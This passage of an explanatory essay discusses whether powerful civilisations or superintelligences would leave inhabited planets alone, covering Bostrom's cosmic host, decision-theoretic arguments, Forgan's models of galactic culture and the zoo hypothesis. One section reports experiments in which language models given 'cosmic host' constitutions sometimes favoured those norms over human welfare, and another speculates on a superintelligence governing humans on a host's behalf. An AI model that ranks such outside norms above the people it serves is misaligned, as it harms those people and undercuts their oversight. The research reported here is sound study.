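| People in a shelter | Less than a billionth | Their planet and their independence |
| The whole Earth | Probably less than a billionth | Their independence and every other planet |

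Even the last row does not guarantee restraint, because the actor could preserve the oceans and forests while governing the people, or let them govern themselves but never allow them off the planet. If the actor owes them room to expand, restraint means giving up more, and how much more depends on how many stars they may have.

Concern for others may make restraint less likely. Soares guessed that humans who met a young alien species would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than grant its wishes or leave it to mature. Christiano replied that when ordinary people want to help someone who dislikes the help, they notice and try something else. Another participant suggested that anyone afraid of ruining the aliens could leave them alone.

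Restraint has the advantage of requiring very little knowledge of a planet's inhabitants. To help them, an actor has to find out what they want, and they may disagree with each other or change their minds. But to choose restraint, an actor has to care about their independence as well as their happiness, or be unusually doubtful about its own judgement, and neither follows from slight kindness. A reader of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* also worried that an AI with small traces of human-like values might have the unpleasant ones too, such as enjoyment of power over others. If so, a planet might be safer with an actor that had no interest in it.

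### The cosmic host

An actor that cares nothing for a planet might still leave it alone if other actors expect it to. Bostrom uses *cosmic host* to mean whatever beings have preferences that dominate the universe at the largest scale. They could be civilisations the size of galaxies, the makers of a simulation in which humans live, or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists, because the universe may be infinite and a host could arise in several independent ways. Its members might share norms, as countries share the Geneva Conventions.

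Neighbouring civilisations could form these norms through ordinary bargaining, but light takes millions of years to travel between even fairly close galaxies. Bostrom suggests that civilisations too far apart to negotiate could instead predict one another's choices and take those predictions into account. The *prisoner's dilemma* helps to explain how. In this puzzle, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays. A prisoner whose partner reasons in exactly the same way can treat her own silence as evidence that he will stay silent too. Applied to restraint, this gives an argument that even a selfish actor might accept:

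1. An actor can hardly be certain that nothing more powerful exists.
2. It would want anything more powerful to leave it alone.
3. If powerful actors reason alike, its treatment of weaker civilisations is evidence of how stronger ones will treat it.
4. It therefore has a selfish reason for restraint.

Many decision theorists reject the last step, because the actor's choice is good news about how distant strangers behave but does not affect what they do. The argument also works only between minds that reason alike, and a machine built to count grass may have little in common with its neighbours. An actor in distress might prefer rescue to being left alone, and the same reasoning would then favour helping others. Bostrom notes that some selfish reasons for following norms depend on uncertainty and may disappear as a civilisation learns more. For instance, an actor that became sure it was the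 strongest would no longer need to set an example for stronger ones.

Bostrom also gives moral reasons for following the host's norms. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger may have reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it. Bostrom uses the example to recommend humility to humans, but it applies at least as well to a capable actor arriving on an inhabited planet, because the newcomer is stronger than the inhabitants and they were there first.

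However, Bostrom thinks the host might not want humans left to themselves, because it may want them to build superintelligence. If the host cares about this part of the universe but cannot reach it, it has little influence here, because humans don't know its norms and have little power beyond one planet. A superintelligence could work out what the norms probably are, understand the reasons for following them, and have the power to carry them out. The host might therefore prefer that humans build a cooperative superintelligence, which would then govern them on the host's behalf, and it might object to delays that made permanent failure much more likely.

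Bostrom adds that the host may prefer newcomers whose wants are easy to satisfy. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An actor with wants like these could leave many planets alone and lose little that it values, whereas one that valued every extra star equally would lose just as much with each star it gave up.

A critique on LessWrong in March 2026 divided this picture into five assumptions: advanced civilisations are rational in some recognisable way, some of them can coordinate, they have stable preferences about the universe at large, those preferences give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence can discover those preferences. Each assumption depends on the ones before it. The critique also distinguished a norm, which several parties keep because they expect one another to, from a rule that one party can impose on the rest with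 almost no effort. Such a rule is just domination, and a weak civilisation's only reason to obey it is prudence.

Even if a host exists, nobody knows its norms. The critique proposed a few that many kinds of mind might accept, including being cautious about irreversible acts and giving priority to preventing extreme suffering. These two norms would conflict on a planet with slaves and parasites, where caution would favour restraint and preventing suffering would favour intervention.

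### Tests on language models

The critique came with some early experiments, which the project page *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* describes. They tested whether current AI models would put a cosmic host's norms ahead of human welfare if they had instructions to take such norms seriously. The design had four steps:

1. A language model played six delegates with different ethical views, one of whom represented the cosmic host, and proposed amendments to a list of principles for an AI.
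2. Another model merged the amendments into a "constitution". One version treated the host's existence as 10% likely, another as 90% likely.
3. Models read a constitution and then answered 30 moral dilemmas, choosing between options that favoured human welfare, less suffering or the host's norms.
4. Comparing their answers with those they gave without a constitution showed how far it had changed their choices.

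Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's side in 18% of cases, and the Claude and GPT models tested did so in 11% or fewer. The 90% constitution raised Gemini's figure to 35%, but Claude Opus 4.6's rose by only 3 percentage points. A different constitution, which left out aliens and simulations and kept only the advice to choose policies that many similar agents could adopt, raised Gemini's figure by 25 percentage points. This suggests that Gemini was responding to more than science-fiction vocabulary.

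One dilemma involved a machine that served cosmic coordination but contained trillions of suffering simulated beings. The 90% constitution made several models less willing to keep the machine running, because that constitution also prioritised preventing severe harm. Instructions meant to favour a cosmic order can lead a model to break up part of that order to protect the individuals inside it.

These tests are very weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. Most results came from three runs per dilemma. Language models wrote both the dilemmas and the constitutions. The dilemmas drew on science fiction, fantasy and Indigenous stories, so the models being tested may have been recognising familiar plots. The constitutions were instructions in a prompt, which may not have the same effect as training. In longer conversations, models often recommended keeping quiet and not expanding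 aggressively, but mainly because that seemed safer for humanity. The tests gave no model real power over a weaker civilisation, so they could not show whether one would hold back.

### One rule and many actors

A shared norm protects a planet only if everyone who can reach it obeys. Suppose *n* actors decide independently, and each breaks the rule with probability *p*. The chance that all of them keep it is

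(1 − *p*)^*n*

If each actor independently has a 1% chance of abandoning restraint, the chance that all of them keep to it is about 37% for 100 actors and about 0.004% for 1,000. For an even chance that all 1,000 keep to it, each would have to be more than 99.9% reliable.

The same calculation applies to a single actor over time. If it has a 1% chance of abandoning restraint in any given million years, it has about a 37% chance of keeping it up for 100 million years. Restraint could end because the actor's government changes, or because it copies its minds to other stars and loses touch with them. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued that once interstellar travel takes few enough resources, a small group can launch a colonising mission against everyone else's wishes. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about ambition in MIRI's essay. Some people stop working once they have a million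 dollars, but others, such as Elon Musk, keep going. Even a lazy superintelligence might build energetic assistants to save itself trouble.

The actors that break the rule are also the ones a planet is most likely to meet. If 99 civilisations stay at home and one settles a million star systems, nearly every planet that meets anybody will meet the settler. Most civilisations could therefore be restrained without much affecting how a planet is treated.

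The formula's most doubtful assumption is that actors behave independently. If there is a 30% chance that some common cause leads them all to follow a rule of restraint, the chance of universal restraint is at least 30%, however many actors there are. Violations of the rule also differ greatly in how much harm they do. A thousand civilisations might leak the occasional radio message without doing much harm, but a single conqueror would be enough to end a planet's self-rule.

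### Whether one culture could bind a galaxy

The common cause might be an old civilisation that passes on its values. In 2011 Thomas Hair suggested that the first civilisation in the galaxy could influence the next, which would influence the one after, until all of them shared a rule against interference. He estimated that the first might have the galaxy to itself for up to 300 million years. Forgan tested how easily this "chain of culture" would break, given that no influence travels faster than light. For each civilisation and the next to arise, Forgan compared the time between them, Δ*t*, with the distance between them, *r*:

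*H* = *c*²Δ*t*² − *r*²

Here *c* is the speed of light. If *H* is negative, the newer civilisation develops radio before any signal from the older one can reach it, so it may form its own views about interference.

In Forgan's simpler model, between 100 and 10,000 civilisations arise at random places in a ring around the galaxy's centre, roughly 23,000 to 29,000 light-years out. The times at which they arise follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 650 million to 1.5 billion years. Across 10,000 runs of each version, *H* repeatedly fell below zero. A more realistic model, which simulated stars, planets and the evolution of life, gave a similar result. Even when civilisations were rare, the chain broke at least once in each of the 30 runs. Forgan concluded that a single culture could cover the galaxy only if some early civilisation lasted long enough to repair the breaks.

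The paper seems to make light much too slow, however. It equates an *H* of 2,000 with about 50 million years of advance signalling, but in its units of kiloparsecs and millions of years, the correct figure is about 150,000 years. Light crosses the whole ring in less than 60,000 years, so a gap of even a million years between two civilisations leaves ample time for a message. A rough correction is possible for the simpler model. If a signal typically takes a time τ to travel between two civilisations, and σ is the standard deviation of their times of origin, the expected number of pairs that arise too close together in time is about

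*n*²τ / (2σ√π)

With τ at 33,000 years and σ at 1.5 billion years, this gives 0.06 pairs for 100 civilisations, 6 for 1,000 and about 600 for 10,000. The chain would therefore probably hold in a sparse galaxy and break often in a crowded one. If civilisations had to visit in person at a tenth of the speed of light, there would be about ten times as many breaks.

Forgan's follow-up, *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, also let civilisations die out. Most versions of that model produced several separate groups instead of one. A single club formed only if civilisations were fairly numerous, lasted several million years on average, and arose at intervals of a few million years or less. Otherwise, too many died out before they could pass anything on.

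A message that arrives in time also has to persuade the people who receive it. If it succeeds, the older civilisation has steered the younger one's development, which the rule forbids. The older civilisation could avoid this by waiting until the younger one was mature before inviting it to agree to the rule, but by then the younger one might already have visited another civilisation.

### What the silence implies

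The astronomer Ben Zuckerman has argued that curious visitors would have come to the Earth long before there were humans to hide from. For about 2.4 billion years, some 8,000 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, the Earth's atmosphere has contained enough oxygen to suggest life. A civilisation with large space telescopes could have noticed the oxygen from many light-years away and sent an expedition, but nobody has found any trace of such a visit.

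A brief expedition might leave nothing that survives a billion years of erosion, so Zuckerman's argument is stronger against settlers than against scientists. Fogg's interdict would cover planets with only microbes, but every actor would have to respect it for billions of years.

In 2024 Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch argued in *Nature Astronomy* that the silence leaves two main possibilities: either Ball's zoo hypothesis is true or there are no other technological civilisations in the galaxy. They found most other explanations implausible. The formula for independent actors can help weigh these two possibilities. If 1,000 actors could reach the Earth, each had a 1% chance of breaking the rule, and humans would notice any breach, then silence would be about 23,000 times more likely in an empty galaxy than in one with those actors. With only ten actors, the ratio would be just 1.1, so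 the silence would be almost no evidence either way. The zoo hypothesis is therefore most credible if there are very few actors, or if something makes the others comply.

### Enforcing restraint

One powerful civilisation could make the rule more reliable by stopping anyone who tried to break it. Whether this counts as intervention depends on what the civilisation is protecting the planet from. If it turns back a fleet of conquerors, the planet's history goes on as it would have without any outsiders. Elliot's defence of national parks, that keeping bulldozers out does not make a forest artificial, applies here. Mill and Walzer would also allow one foreign power to counter another.

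But a guardian that turned back a fleet of doctors would be deciding for dying people that they should not have help somebody else was willing to give. It could not defend itself as a bystander who had done nothing. To be fair to the inhabitants, it would have to judge what each outsider might offer and let some through. It would then be running the planet's foreign relations without the inhabitants' knowledge.

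A guardian able to stop every other actor could also do whatever it liked to the planets it protected. Several guardians could restrain one another, but each additional guardian would be one more that might abuse its position. Guardians could watch only the routes between stars and stay away from the planets, but a determined rule-breaker might then slip past them.

The hardest case is when the protected civilisation learns to travel between stars. It is then a capable actor itself, so the rule that protected it also forbids it to settle or visit other inhabited planets, although it never agreed to this. If it is about to build a superintelligence that might expand without limit, its guardian has a reason to step in even earlier. It would be fairest to tell the civilisation about the rule before it can break it, but that would require contact.
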